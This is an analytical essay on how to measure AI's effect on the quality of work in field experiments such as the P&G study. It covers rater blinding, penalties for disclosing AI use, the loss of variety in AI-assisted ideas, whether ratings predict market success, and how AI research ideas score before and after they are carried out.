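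A common template makes documents easier to compare, because raters find the same information in the same place. But without word limits, the documents can still differ greatly in length, as they did with the P&G form. A template can also prompt participants. A box labelled "resources needed" reminds everyone to think about resources, when otherwise a chatbot might have reminded only the people who had one. The template may therefore narrow the gap between the groups by improving the control group's work.

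### Rewriting everything in one style

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research proposals by 49 experts in natural language processing with proposals generated by an AI system. They say that an evaluation involves an idea, its write-up and a judgement of the write-up, and that differences in the write-up can distort the judgement.

For each topic that an expert chose, the AI system produced a proposal on the same topic, so that raters would not be comparing popular topics with dull ones. Experts and AI used the same template, with fields for the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, examples and a fallback plan. A language model, instructed not to change the content, then rewrote all the proposals in the same style and format. One author read every human proposal to check that nothing was missing.

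In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. This is reassuring, but the proposals could still have differed in ways that affected their scores. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. If the rewriting left those lengths roughly unchanged, a judge who attributed every proposal of more than about 1,040 words to AI would have been right about 72 percent of the time. The judges apparently didn't use this clue, but raters might still have credited the longer proposals for thoroughness without wondering who wrote them.

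Rewriting can also remove things that mattered. Si and colleagues suspected that people write in a more engaging and informal tone than AI does, and an author's enthusiasm may be a fair sign of how well they understand the idea. Rewriting can also hide confusion, since a muddled paragraph sometimes reveals a muddled plan. In a field experiment, clear writing is part of what AI gives people, so when a model rewrites the control group's proposals, that group receives part of the treatment. The remaining difference measures only what AI did for the substance, which is the right measure for a company choosing product ideas but the wrong one for press releases, where the writing is the product.

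Researchers can measure both parts by having different raters score the original and the rewritten versions. Suppose the averages came out like this:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| With AI | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.6 |

About 0.6 points of the gain would then remain if all the proposals were presented the same way, and the other 0.4 would depend on how they were written. At P&G, this would take another round of about 1,600 ratings but no new participants, because raters could still use the existing proposals.

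### Rating the claims alone

The most drastic option is to remove the original prose before rating. Someone who does not know which experimental condition each proposal came from lists its main claims in short, plain sentences, such as "sell refills by subscription" or "print the dose on the cap". Raters then score the list.

Length can still affect the scores here through the number of claims. A 900-word proposal will usually yield a longer list than a 400-word one, so the researchers should either take the same number of claims from each or report the number and average quality separately. The person making the lists also has to decide what counts as a main claim, so a second person should redo some of the lists to show how much depends on that decision.

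A list of claims omits the argument that connects them. Two proposals may both recommend selling refills by subscription, one because its author worked out how often families run out and the other because subscriptions are fashionable. A manager deciding what to fund would want to know the difference, so it would be a mistake to treat the score for the claims as the true score and the rest of the proposal as decoration.

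### When raters suspect AI

These designs all deal with the text, but raters may also respond to what they believe about its origin, even if the researchers tell them nothing. Each P&G rater scored about 70 proposals, roughly half of which came from people with AI. By the summer of 2024, many business students must have known what ChatGPT's writing looked like.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that audiences did not suspect AI in professional-quality public health messages when nobody disclosed it. But a rater who reads 70 answers to similar problems has more material to judge from than someone reading a health message. Researchers can check whether raters recognized AI use by asking them, after scoring, to guess which works involved it. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. If they are much better,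 the scores may reflect raters' attitudes toward AI, which the disclosure experiments suggest are more often unfavorable than favorable.

### What happens when people are told

The cleanest disclosure experiments keep the work identical and change only what people believe about how it was made. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) reports on 1,026 engineers who evaluated the same Python code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

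This 9 percent penalty does not show that disclosing AI use would cancel the 9.6 percent gain in quality for individuals with AI at P&G, because the engineers were judging a person and the P&G raters were judging a proposal. Thinking less of the engineer may be reasonable, since producing good code without help is better evidence of skill than producing it with AI, but that does not explain why the penalty was larger for women.

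*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The penalty appeared across different measures, contexts and kinds of writing, and it persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. According to *The authenticity penalty* (2026), a summary for publishers, the research comprised 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants. The researchers traced the effect to perceived authenticity, which probably matters more for a poem than for a plan to sell toothbrushes, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to business proposals.

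In 13 experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to art, *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people also trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, and less still when a third party exposed the use. The effect was weaker among evaluators with a favorable view of technology. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), attributes the loss of trust to a feeling that using AI breaks with normal practice, shows less commitment and makes the work less authentic. If so, part of the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. The blogger Vivian Voss describes four experiments from 2025, with more than 4,400 participants, in which the penalty largely disappeared when the evaluator also used AI.

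Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), however, tested labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* and found that labeled messages were just as persuasive as unlabeled ones. People may accept an argument while thinking less of whoever submitted it, which would reconcile this finding with the other results. In the health experiment, though, disclosing AI use at the start made the messages less credible, and readers retained 17 percent less of the information. A label may therefore change how closely people read, and a rater who reads less closely may miss both the strengths of a good proposal and the errors in a bad one.

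### From blinded ratings to workplaces

Managers, clients and colleagues, unlike blinded raters, often know or find out that someone used AI. How much this matters depends on what the document is for.

Blinded scores may be worst at predicting how recipients react to a delicate email, one of the tasks in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Recipients value such an email partly because the sender seems to have taken some trouble over it. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a study in which people called supervisors lazy or insincere after learning that AI had largely written their messages, especially messages of congratulation. An experienced professional who grades such an email without knowing that AI largely wrote it may be right about its tact and still overestimate how well it will be received.

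A lower score after AI use is disclosed is not always a sign of prejudice. Sincerity hardly matters in a product proposal, and the people deciding are more likely to ask whether the idea will work. Knowing that AI was used can help them judge that. At BCG, wrong recommendations written with AI were more coherent than right ones written without it, so a client who knew about the AI would have had good reason to give less weight to a fluent argument and check the figures.

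The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes white-collar workers who hide how much they use AI for fear of losing credit. One worker, who had spent over a year speeding up a medical manufacturing process, recalls that her manager asked her to present the project as if the chatbot Claude had done it. As long as workers succeed in hiding their AI use, their managers are in the same position as blinded raters, and the experimental scores may transfer fairly well. If that use is later revealed, the results of Schilke and Reimann suggest that trust will fall further than if the workers had disclosed it at the start. Long and colleagues likewise found substantial damage to the source's trustworthiness when disclosure came late.

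The penalty also matters less when everyone uses AI, because a manager who marks down all the proposals equally will still choose the same ones. It puts people at a disadvantage when their AI use is visible and their rivals' is not.

A field experiment could measure the penalty directly by truthfully telling a random half of the raters which proposals came from people who had AI. Each rater should see labels on all the proposals or on none, because someone who sees only a few labels will guess the purpose of the study. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the gain found in blind ratings remains when raters know which people had AI, at least for raters who resemble the company's own managers.

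## Measuring novelty in one idea and variety across many

Raters usually judge proposals one at a time, so even accurate scores can't show whether a company's employees are all proposing the same thing. This matters when everyone uses the same few chatbots, because a company may end up with many well-rated copies of one idea.

### Novelty scores, existing products and variety

A novelty score is a rater's opinion of how original one idea is. Researchers can also measure how much an idea differs from what companies already sell, patent or publish. Variety is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another.

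Ideas that are novel individually can form a set with almost no variety. If ten employees all propose a toothbrush whose handle grows into a plant when buried, raters may find each proposal highly original, and no shop may sell anything similar, but the ten proposals are nearly identical. A set can also be varied without being novel, as when ten products are copied from different supermarket shelves.

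The same calculation can measure novelty or variety, depending on what researchers compare an idea with. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to push language models away from obvious ideas, measures novelty as an idea's distance from a collection of common ideas. Its researchers also replaced that collection with the ideas of all the models they tested, to measure how closely the models resembled one another.

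### Computing variety from text

Software can estimate variety with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method:

| Idea | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Refill pouch | (4, 3) |
| Refill subscription | (3, 4) |
| Musical toothbrush | (−3, 4) |

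Each embedding is an arrow from the point (0, 0), and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. To calculate it, researchers multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. All three arrows here have a length of 5, so the similarity of the two refill ideas is:

(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

Subtracting this from 1 gives a cosine distance of 0.04. The musical toothbrush is 1.00 from the pouch and 0.72 from the subscription, so the average distance in the set is 0.59. If the third person had also proposed the pouch, the average would have been 0.03.

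These distances have no natural unit. A distance of 0.06 may be large with one embedding model and tiny with another, so researchers can compare results only if they come from the same model, and preferably the same task.

Two sets of ideas can also have the same average distance but contain different numbers of distinct ideas. Five copies of the pouch and five of the musical toothbrush have an average distance of 0.56, as would ten different ideas that were each 0.56 from every other. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) therefore distinguishes how many kinds of idea a set contains, how evenly the ideas are spread among them, and how far apart the kinds are.

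Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so two different ideas written in a chatbot's usual prose may look more alike than they are. Embeddings can also miss differences that matter to people, as *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) acknowledges. Researchers can check results based on embeddings by having people group the ideas by main concept without knowing which texts involved AI.

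A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, but one unusual idea affects 99 of them. Researchers who treat the pairs as independent observations will greatly overstate how certain they are.

### Original one at a time, alike together

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser studied people who wrote stories with or without plot ideas from AI. According to the summary in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), raters found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were more similar to one another.

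Lee and Chung found the same effect in a series of brainstorming experiments that randomly assigned people to work with or without ChatGPT on tasks such as choosing a gift or designing a toy. Each person submitted one idea, and raters scored the ChatGPT users' ideas 0.32 to 1.88 SD higher on creativity. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results from the original data and code, which confirms the calculations but isn't a new experiment.

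In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) used Lee and Chung's data to measure variety. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". An idea counted as unique if it shared no concept with any other idea in its set. Only 6 percent of the ChatGPT ideas were unique, compared with all the ideas in the human group. Ideas in a larger set have more chances to overlap, so the sets being compared should contain the same number of ideas.

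A rater who reads about one Build-a-Breeze Castle may reasonably find it original. If one concept accounts for a tenth of all ideas and each rater reads five at random, a rater has about an 8 percent chance of seeing it more than once. Raters who read dozens of ideas will notice the repetition, but they may mark down the later copies, which would make an idea's novelty score depend on when they read it. Showing each rater the ideas in a different random order spreads this effect evenly across ideas, but the scores still don't measure variety.

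Across five of the experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* The comparisons reuse the same data, so they provide much less evidence than 45 separate experiments would. One experiment showed no clear drop in variety, and Meincke and colleagues suggest its task may have been so narrow that people had little room to differ even without ChatGPT.

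*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found the same pattern. People with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on creativity than people without it, but the variety of their ideas was 0.86 SD lower. The sizes of the gain and the loss can't be compared directly, because they are on different measures and the practical value of one SD on either is unknown.

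### A human crowd against GPT-4

Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future?*, compared business ideas from a human crowd with ideas from GPT-4. The ideas concerned the circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of throwing them away. The human ideas came from an online contest in early 2023 that paid $10 for each entry and $1,000 for the best one. After removing incomplete and off-topic entries, the researchers kept 125 of 310.

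The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same problem. In some prompts, they also gave it a real contestant's job title and continent, or told it to act as an expert such as Elon Musk. They call the results "human-AI solutions" because people designed the prompts. But the researchers did not randomly assign workers to use AI, so the study compares two sources of ideas and can't show how access to AI would have changed the contestants' work.

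In the working paper by Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2023), the 300 raters were American adults recruited online. They had to be at least moderately interested in the circular economy and have either two years of work experience or a score of at least three out of five on a knowledge test. Each rated 3 human and 10 GPT-4 solutions without knowing which were which. To measure novelty, the researchers asked how different a solution was from existing ones, which raters had to judge from memory. The value score was the average of a solution's ratings for benefit to the planet and financial value to businesses.

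The researchers used GPT-4 in two ways. They either started a separate session for each idea, or asked for several ideas in one session and told GPT-4 to make each one different from the last. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Human crowd | GPT-4, separate sessions | GPT-4, told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.50 (0.51) | 3.30 (0.39) | 3.47 (0.34) |
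| Value | 3.35 (0.34) | 3.51 (0.22) | 3.53 (0.24) |

The published article concludes that the crowd's solutions were more novel than GPT-4's, both on average and when comparing only the most novel solutions from each, while GPT-4's solutions had higher value and overall quality.

The working paper has stronger evidence for a difference in value than in average novelty. Its main model gives p < 0.001 for novelty, but it accounts only for differences between raters and between batches of solutions, so it treats 17 ratings of one idea almost as if they were ratings of 17 ideas. Comparing the average novelty scores of the 54 human and 180 GPT-4 solutions gives a gap of 0.12 points (p = 0.12; 95 percent confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.27). The 0.18-point gap in value is clear in both analyses.

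The raters may also have noticed repetition. If the ten GPT-4 solutions in a batch resembled one another, each would have seemed less original than it would alone. A batch with equal numbers of solutions from each source would have been fairer.

Telling GPT-4 to make each idea different raised average novelty by 0.17 points without lowering value. This nearly closed the gap with the crowd's average, but raters were still 5.9 percentage points less likely to give the highest novelty rating to these ideas than to human ones.

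Combining novelty and value into one score hides these differences. *Generative AI & Creative Problem Solving*, a 2024 talk by Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score. The crowd averaged 12.26 and GPT-4 about 12.32, with no significant difference. The better source still depended on whether a company wanted an unusual idea or a useful one.

The researchers also measured variety using the cosine distance between solutions, which averaged 0.058 between GPT-4 solutions and 0.119 between GPT-4 and human solutions. The human solutions differed more from one another than the GPT-4 solutions did. GPT-4 and human solutions covered a similar range of industries, partly because some prompts told GPT-4 to write about industries that contestants had chosen.

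### Why the Procter & Gamble findings are compatible

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that AI raised both novelty and quality scores, and that the gap in quality between each participant's best and worst ideas hardly changed. These results seem to conflict with its embedding analysis, which found that the solutions written with AI were more alike. The article mentions this similarity in an endnote and gives no figure for it.

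If two employees each write five ideas and raters score each list 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the gap between best and worst is four points for both. The gap would be the same if both had written the same five ideas, and raters could still find every idea novel. The gap measures how much quality varies within one person's list, while the embeddings compare different people's ideas. An unchanged gap is therefore not evidence that AI preserved the variety of the company's ideas.

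The similarity may come partly from the style of text copied from the AI, or from the training and recommended prompts that everyone with AI received. To test whether the ideas themselves converged, the researchers could take equal numbers of solutions to one business problem produced with and without AI, and have someone who doesn't know which solutions used AI count the different concepts in each group.

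### Whether better prompts restore variety

Some of the convergence comes from how people use AI. Meincke and colleagues note that participants often typed similar prompts. They recommend varying the prompts, breaking the task into steps, starting with human ideas and using several AI models.

Using several models may increase variety less than expected. In *IDEAFix*, some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models remained similar and leaned heavily toward digital technology. Other work, including *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), questions the strength of the evidence that models are similar. Even if models produce very similar ideas, people may still add their own, so experiments need to measure the variety of what people finally submit.

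Working with AI doesn't always reduce variety. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people and AI agents tried to guess a hidden word, with feedback on how close each guess was in meaning. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI, and people made more unique guesses when AI was present. But each player could see the group's best guess so far and its score, which gave them a reason to try something else. Employees who consult a chatbot separately usually can't see what their colleagues have proposed.

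### When lost variety costs money

A company that needs one sound press release loses little if its employees would all have written similar ones. Variety matters more to a company that collects many product ideas and develops only the best, because it gives the company a wider range to choose from.

Suppose one company has ten distinct ideas that would earn an average of $5 million each, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and their profits are independent of one another. A second company has ten near-duplicates that would earn an average of $5.8 million each, with the same standard deviation, but nine tenths of the variation in their profits is shared. For example, if they are all refill pouches and customers dislike refills, they will all do badly.

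If profits follow a bell curve and the company can identify the best idea, then:

expected profit of the best of ten = average + 1.54 × SD × √(1 − correlation)

The correlation measures how strongly the ideas' profits rise and fall together. It is 0 for the distinct ideas and 0.9 for the near-duplicates. The table shows the expected profit of the chosen idea, in millions of dollars.

| How the company chooses | Ten distinct ideas | Ten near-duplicates |
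|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| By ratings that barely track profit | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Always finds the best | 8.1 | 6.8 |

The middle row assumes that ratings correlate at 0.2 with profit among the distinct ideas, and that raters' errors are equally large for both sets. Distinct ideas are the better choice only when that correlation exceeds about 0.3. Variety is therefore most valuable to companies that are good at choosing among their ideas. At P&G, participants with AI chose their best idea less often than pairs without it.

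A smaller loss of variety can be worth accepting. If AI raises average profit by 0.37 SD, the size of the gain in rated quality for individuals at P&G, and the company always finds the best of ten ideas, it still earns more on average as long as the correlation between the ideas' profits stays below about 0.42. Nobody has measured this correlation for the P&G proposals. Cosine similarity is a poor substitute, because two very different products may fail for the same reason, and a small difference in price may determine which of two similar products sells.

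Duplication between competitors matters too. If they use the same chatbot and launch the same product, they will split the customers. A company can check its own employees' proposals for duplicates, but it can't see its competitors' proposals.

### How novelty affects an overall score

Experts may mark a proposal down for being novel. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned proposals to evaluators in a grant competition at a leading research university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

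*The Cybernetic Teammate* cites this study to support its rating dimensions, but its raters don't seem to have penalized novelty in the same way, since AI raised both novelty and quality scores. The halo effect may explain the difference, because Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by comparing proposals with earlier research, independently of the evaluators' opinions.

If raters dislike unfamiliar ideas, AI could raise overall scores by making proposals more conventional. The results of Boussioux and colleagues fit this possibility, since the GPT-4 solutions were less novel but scored higher for overall quality. However, they also scored higher for value, which alone may explain the higher overall scores. To test the two explanations, researchers could compare proposals with equal value scores and check whether the more novel ones score lower overall. Novelty would preferably be measured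 as distance from existing products, without relying on the same raters.

Such a penalty may be reasonable for a company that can afford only one project, because novel proposals may fail more often. But a company that funds twenty projects and needs one great success may prefer novel proposals, so it needs separate scores for novelty and value.

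## Testing whether ratings predict market success

A rater who gives a product idea a high score for value is making a forecast, which researchers can check by seeing whether the idea sells. Predictive validity is how closely early scores track later market results. Much of the evidence on it predates ChatGPT and concerns inventors, start-ups and household gadgets. If experts can't tell which of those ideas will sell, a rise in their scores for work done with AI is weak evidence that the work will sell better.

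### How well experts rank ideas

The Canadian Innovation Centre evaluates ideas for inventors, who paid about $185 for the service in 1995. An analyst, typically an engineer, compares each idea with similar earlier ones and rates 37 attributes, such as potential sales and tooling costs. The analyst combines these ratings by intuition into an overall grade, which colleagues discuss at a meeting before agreeing on a final grade. The work takes five to seven hours per idea.

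Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, compared the grades with inventors' answers to telephone surveys about whether they had ever started selling the product.

| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Share sold | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommended for development) | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B (may go forward, but needs more data) | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
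| C (may go forward, modest returns likely) | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D (doubtful) | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E (strongly advised to stop) | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the first period, the grades ranked the ideas well. If A, B and C count as forecasts of success and D and E as forecasts of failure, the forecasts correlated with outcomes at 0.38. In the second period, the analysts gave most ideas a D, and the counts in the table imply a correlation of only about 0.15. Among the ideas that reached the market, the grades also tracked profit. The median return was 26 percent for ideas with an A or B, −13 percent for a C and −28.5 percent for a D.

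The share of correct forecasts is a poor guide to predictive validity when success is rare. The analysts were right about 79 percent of the ideas in the first period and 81 percent in the second, although the correlation had fallen by more than half. Predicting failure for every idea would have been right 89 and 91 percent of the time, but would not have helped any inventor. *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* (Astebro and Elhedhli, 2006) reports that a model that counts an idea's good and bad attributes separately predicted 86 percent of outcomes in a later sample. This figure measures the model's accuracy rather than the experts', and it means little without the share of ideas that succeeded.

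Ratings that rank ideas well can also be too optimistic. Of the 148 ideas that earned an A, B or C in the first period, 103 never sold. Åstebro and Koehler argue that the analysts concentrated on each idea's particular strengths and neglected how rarely any idea succeeds. This may be a little harsh, since a C indicated only modest returns and the analysts never stated probabilities. A company would need those probabilities to convert ratings into expected revenue, but a ranking is enough if it only wants to pick its five best proposals.

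Ratings predicted market success less well for start-ups, and how well they did so depended on the industry. MIT's Venture Mentoring Service gives entrepreneurs free advice. When a venture joins, a staff member writes a short summary of it in a standard form and tone. About 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives then decide from the summary alone whether they want to work with the venture. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) used the mentors' interest as a rating of 652 ventures. When interest was one SD higher, a venture was 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach the market, compared with an average of 22.4 percent. This is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.09 after adjusting for the ventures' other characteristics.

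*Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could distinguish better from worse ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not effectively in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or enterprise software. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 2015 sample had more ventures in the industries where experts failed (384) than in those where they succeeded (221).

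P&G's proposals differ from start-ups in important ways, since the company already has factories, brands and shelf space. But P&G sells consumer products, and experienced people had trouble recognizing promising ventures in that industry from a written summary.

### Consumers, crowds and specialists

Consumers may be better than experts at predicting what consumers will buy. *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2014) studied Quirky, a company that ran weekly contests for product ideas, developed the best ones and sold them in its online store. Kornish and Ulrich had two groups rate the original ideas behind 160 products from the store. *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (Bettencourt, 2017), a summary for marketers, explains that consumers rated how likely they were to buy each product on a five-point scale. Experts in marketing and product development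 scored the ideas from 1 to 10 by how many units they expected to sell. Neither group knew Quirky's products.

Kornish and Ulrich found that an idea consumers rated one standard deviation higher had about 51 percent higher sales. The experts' scores also predicted sales, but less well, and they poorly predicted the number of units sold, which the experts had tried to estimate. Ratings from as few as 20 consumers gave reliable predictions.

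The ratings of the raw ideas predicted how much consumers wanted the finished designs better than consumers' interest in those designs predicted market results. A rater who correctly foresees a product's appeal to consumers may therefore still misjudge its sales.

Specialist knowledge did not help much at MIT either. Most of the ratings' predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Scott and colleagues caution that this does not show expertise makes an individual mentor a worse judge, because few mentors were specialists in any one industry. They suggest the ratings were predictive because they combined many people's different opinions.

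Ethan Mollick, who later worked on the P&G experiment, made a similar comparison in the arts. In *Wisdom or Madness?* (2016), Mollick and Nanda asked experts to judge theater projects that had sought crowdfunding. The crowd and the experts mostly agreed. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have rejected. These projects turned out no worse than those both groups supported, so the experts' approval did not detectably help predict the results.

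Using students to rate the P&G proposals may therefore be less of a weakness than it seems. It may matter more that each proposal received only about three ratings, far fewer than 20, and that nobody asked the raters whether they would buy the product.

### Ideas that nobody developed

Sales figures exist only for launched products, which causes selection bias. Quirky's 160 products had already won contests that attracted more than 100 ideas each week, so the 51 percent figure describes differences among winners. Nobody knows how the losing ideas would have sold.

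Testing ratings only on the ideas a company chose to develop usually makes the ratings look less useful than they are. Suppose that a score correlates at 0.4 with value across all of a company's ideas, and that the company develops the top-scoring tenth. If scores and values both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the developed ideas will be only about 0.18. Those ideas all have similarly high scores, so the scores explain less of the differences in sales. This may be one reason why, in earlier studies that Scott and colleagues describe, investors' assessments were only weakly related to the later performance of the ventures they funded.

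The company may also develop a low-scoring idea that has some other advantage, such as a valuable patent. The low-scoring ideas that it launches will therefore be unusually good in other ways and may sell as well as the rest. An analyst who looked only at launched products could conclude that the score was worthless, even though many of the low-scoring ideas that were never launched would have failed.

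Ratings can also look more accurate than they are if they influence the result. The Canadian inventors received their grades, and an inventor who got an E may have given up on a product that would have sold. Åstebro and Koehler recognize this risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The correlation at MIT is smaller but easier to trust, because entrepreneurs did not learn how many mentors were interested, and each venture started with only two to four mentors however popular it was.

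To learn how well the scores predict success, managers at P&G would need to develop some proposals regardless of their scores. They could choose a few at random from those that are safe and affordable to test.

### Why a good predictor can misjudge AI

Even if quality scores predict value across proposals, AI could raise the scores without raising the value. Exam grades predict earnings, but a school that gave its students the answers would raise their grades without raising their earnings.

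AI may raise a product proposal's score through its presentation, such as headings and a confident tone. These can't persuade customers to buy a toothbrush, because customers never read the proposal for it. AI may also change a product's commercial value in ways that raters miss. It might alert an employee to an expensive technical problem or give a competitor the same product idea, and neither would necessarily affect the score.

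Medical researchers have long faced this problem. Heart attack patients with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for using a surrogate outcome in place of the real one. Applied to ratings, its central requirement is:

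P(V | S, Z) = P(V | S)

V is the work's market value, S is its score, and Z is whether the researchers assigned its creator to use AI. P(V | S) is the probability of each possible value among works with a particular score. The equation requires these probabilities to be the same whether or not the creator was assigned to use AI. The score must also contain some information about value, or it would be useless even if the equation held.

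If value rises by a constant amount for each SD of score, the effect of AI on value has two parts:

effect on value = effect on score × value per SD of score + difference in value at the same score

Under Prentice's condition, the last term is zero. Researchers can use sales data from before generative AI to help estimate the value per SD, but not the last term, because none of those products involved AI.

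### A worked example

At P&G, AI raised the scores of individuals by 0.37 SD. Suppose that value rises by 0.2 SD for each SD of score. This number is hypothetical, but it lies between the correlations of 0.38 and 0.15 for the Canadian grades. If Prentice's condition holds, the effect on value is:

0.37 × 0.2 = 0.074 SD

The effect is small. If value follows a bell curve, the average proposal made with AI would be worth more than about 53 percent of the proposals made without it.

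Now suppose that half the 0.37 SD rise in scores came from polish that buyers ignore. Only 0.185 SD then reflects better ideas, and the effect on value falls to 0.037 SD. If AI also makes the products more like competitors' and this lowers each product's value by 0.1 SD, the total effect is −0.063 SD. Raters would have recorded the same improvement in all three cases.

The condition can also fail in a way that makes the estimate of AI's effect too low. One proposal may outscore another partly because it had more generous raters, so the gap in their scores tends to exaggerate the gap in quality. These differences between raters mostly cancel out in the averages of two large groups. If the 0.37 SD rise in ratings reflects only better quality, each SD of that rise therefore corresponds to more value than an SD between two individual proposals. With a reliability of 0.56, and if raters' errors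 are unrelated to value, the effect on value would be 0.074 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.13 SD. If half the rise came from polish, the effect would be about 0.07 SD again.

An experiment that measured value directly would avoid these assumptions, but it would need about 2,900 products in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.074 SD. Few companies launch that many. A more realistic approach is to combine many experiments that measure both ratings and sales, perhaps for cheaper products, and check whether larger gains in ratings go with larger gains in sales.

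### Hundreds of millions of dollars

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, the P&G study, makes a good point about rare successes when it mentions hundreds of millions of dollars in extra revenue, although the researchers observed no commercial decisions. If one proposal in a hundred is good enough to become a hit and value follows a bell curve, raising the average by 0.074 SD increases the share of hits from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. If each hit earns $500 million, the extra 0.2 percentage points are worth about $1 million per proposal, roughly what the researchers say the whole workshop would cost. A company that can recognize its hits could therefore profit greatly from an improvement too small to notice in most of its products.

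The calculation assumes that AI does not change how much value varies. If the average rises by 0.074 SD but the spread shrinks by 5 percent, the share of hits falls to about 0.9 percent. Among individuals at P&G, rated quality varied about 15 percent less with AI than without it. If the market value of their products also varied less, AI could have improved the average proposal while reducing the number of hits.

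The researchers don't say how much the probability of success increases or how much revenue a successful product brings in. If one product's chance of success rises by one percentage point, the product must bring in $20 billion if it succeeds to add $200 million in expected revenue. A brand that sells $1 billion a year for 20 years would bring in that much, and smaller gains in expected revenue across hundreds of proposals could also add up to $200 million. But the profit would be smaller than the revenue, and a new toothbrush may take many of its sales from P&G's existing ones.

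Quirky's sales allow another rough estimate for P&G, if we assume that consumers' intention to buy is interchangeable with students' quality scores and that Prentice's condition holds. If an idea rated 1 SD better sells 51 percent more, one rated 0.37 SD better should sell about 16 percent more, which would be a lot of money for a company as large as P&G. Both assumptions are needed because the 51 percent figure is based on consumers' intention to buy, and on ideas written without generative AI.

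The possibility of a large gain is a good reason to fund further tests, but it is not an estimate of what P&G gained. The experiment could not measure a change of a fraction of a percentage point in the chance of a hit, so that chance may have risen or fallen.

### Rating research ideas before and after the research

Two studies of scientific research show how scores can change when people carry out the ideas. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that expert raters judged AI-generated research proposals more novel than those written by human experts, even after a model had rewritten all of them in the same style. The raters also gave the AI proposals higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness. They scored the proposals before anyone had run the experiments.

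For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a randomly assigned idea, without learning whether it came from a person or an AI system. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Participants could adjust experimental details, such as which datasets to use, but not substantially change the proposed method. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished within the three months allowed. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote it up in a short paper.

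Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their average scores with the scores the same ideas received as proposals, on scales from 1 to 10.

| | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
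| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

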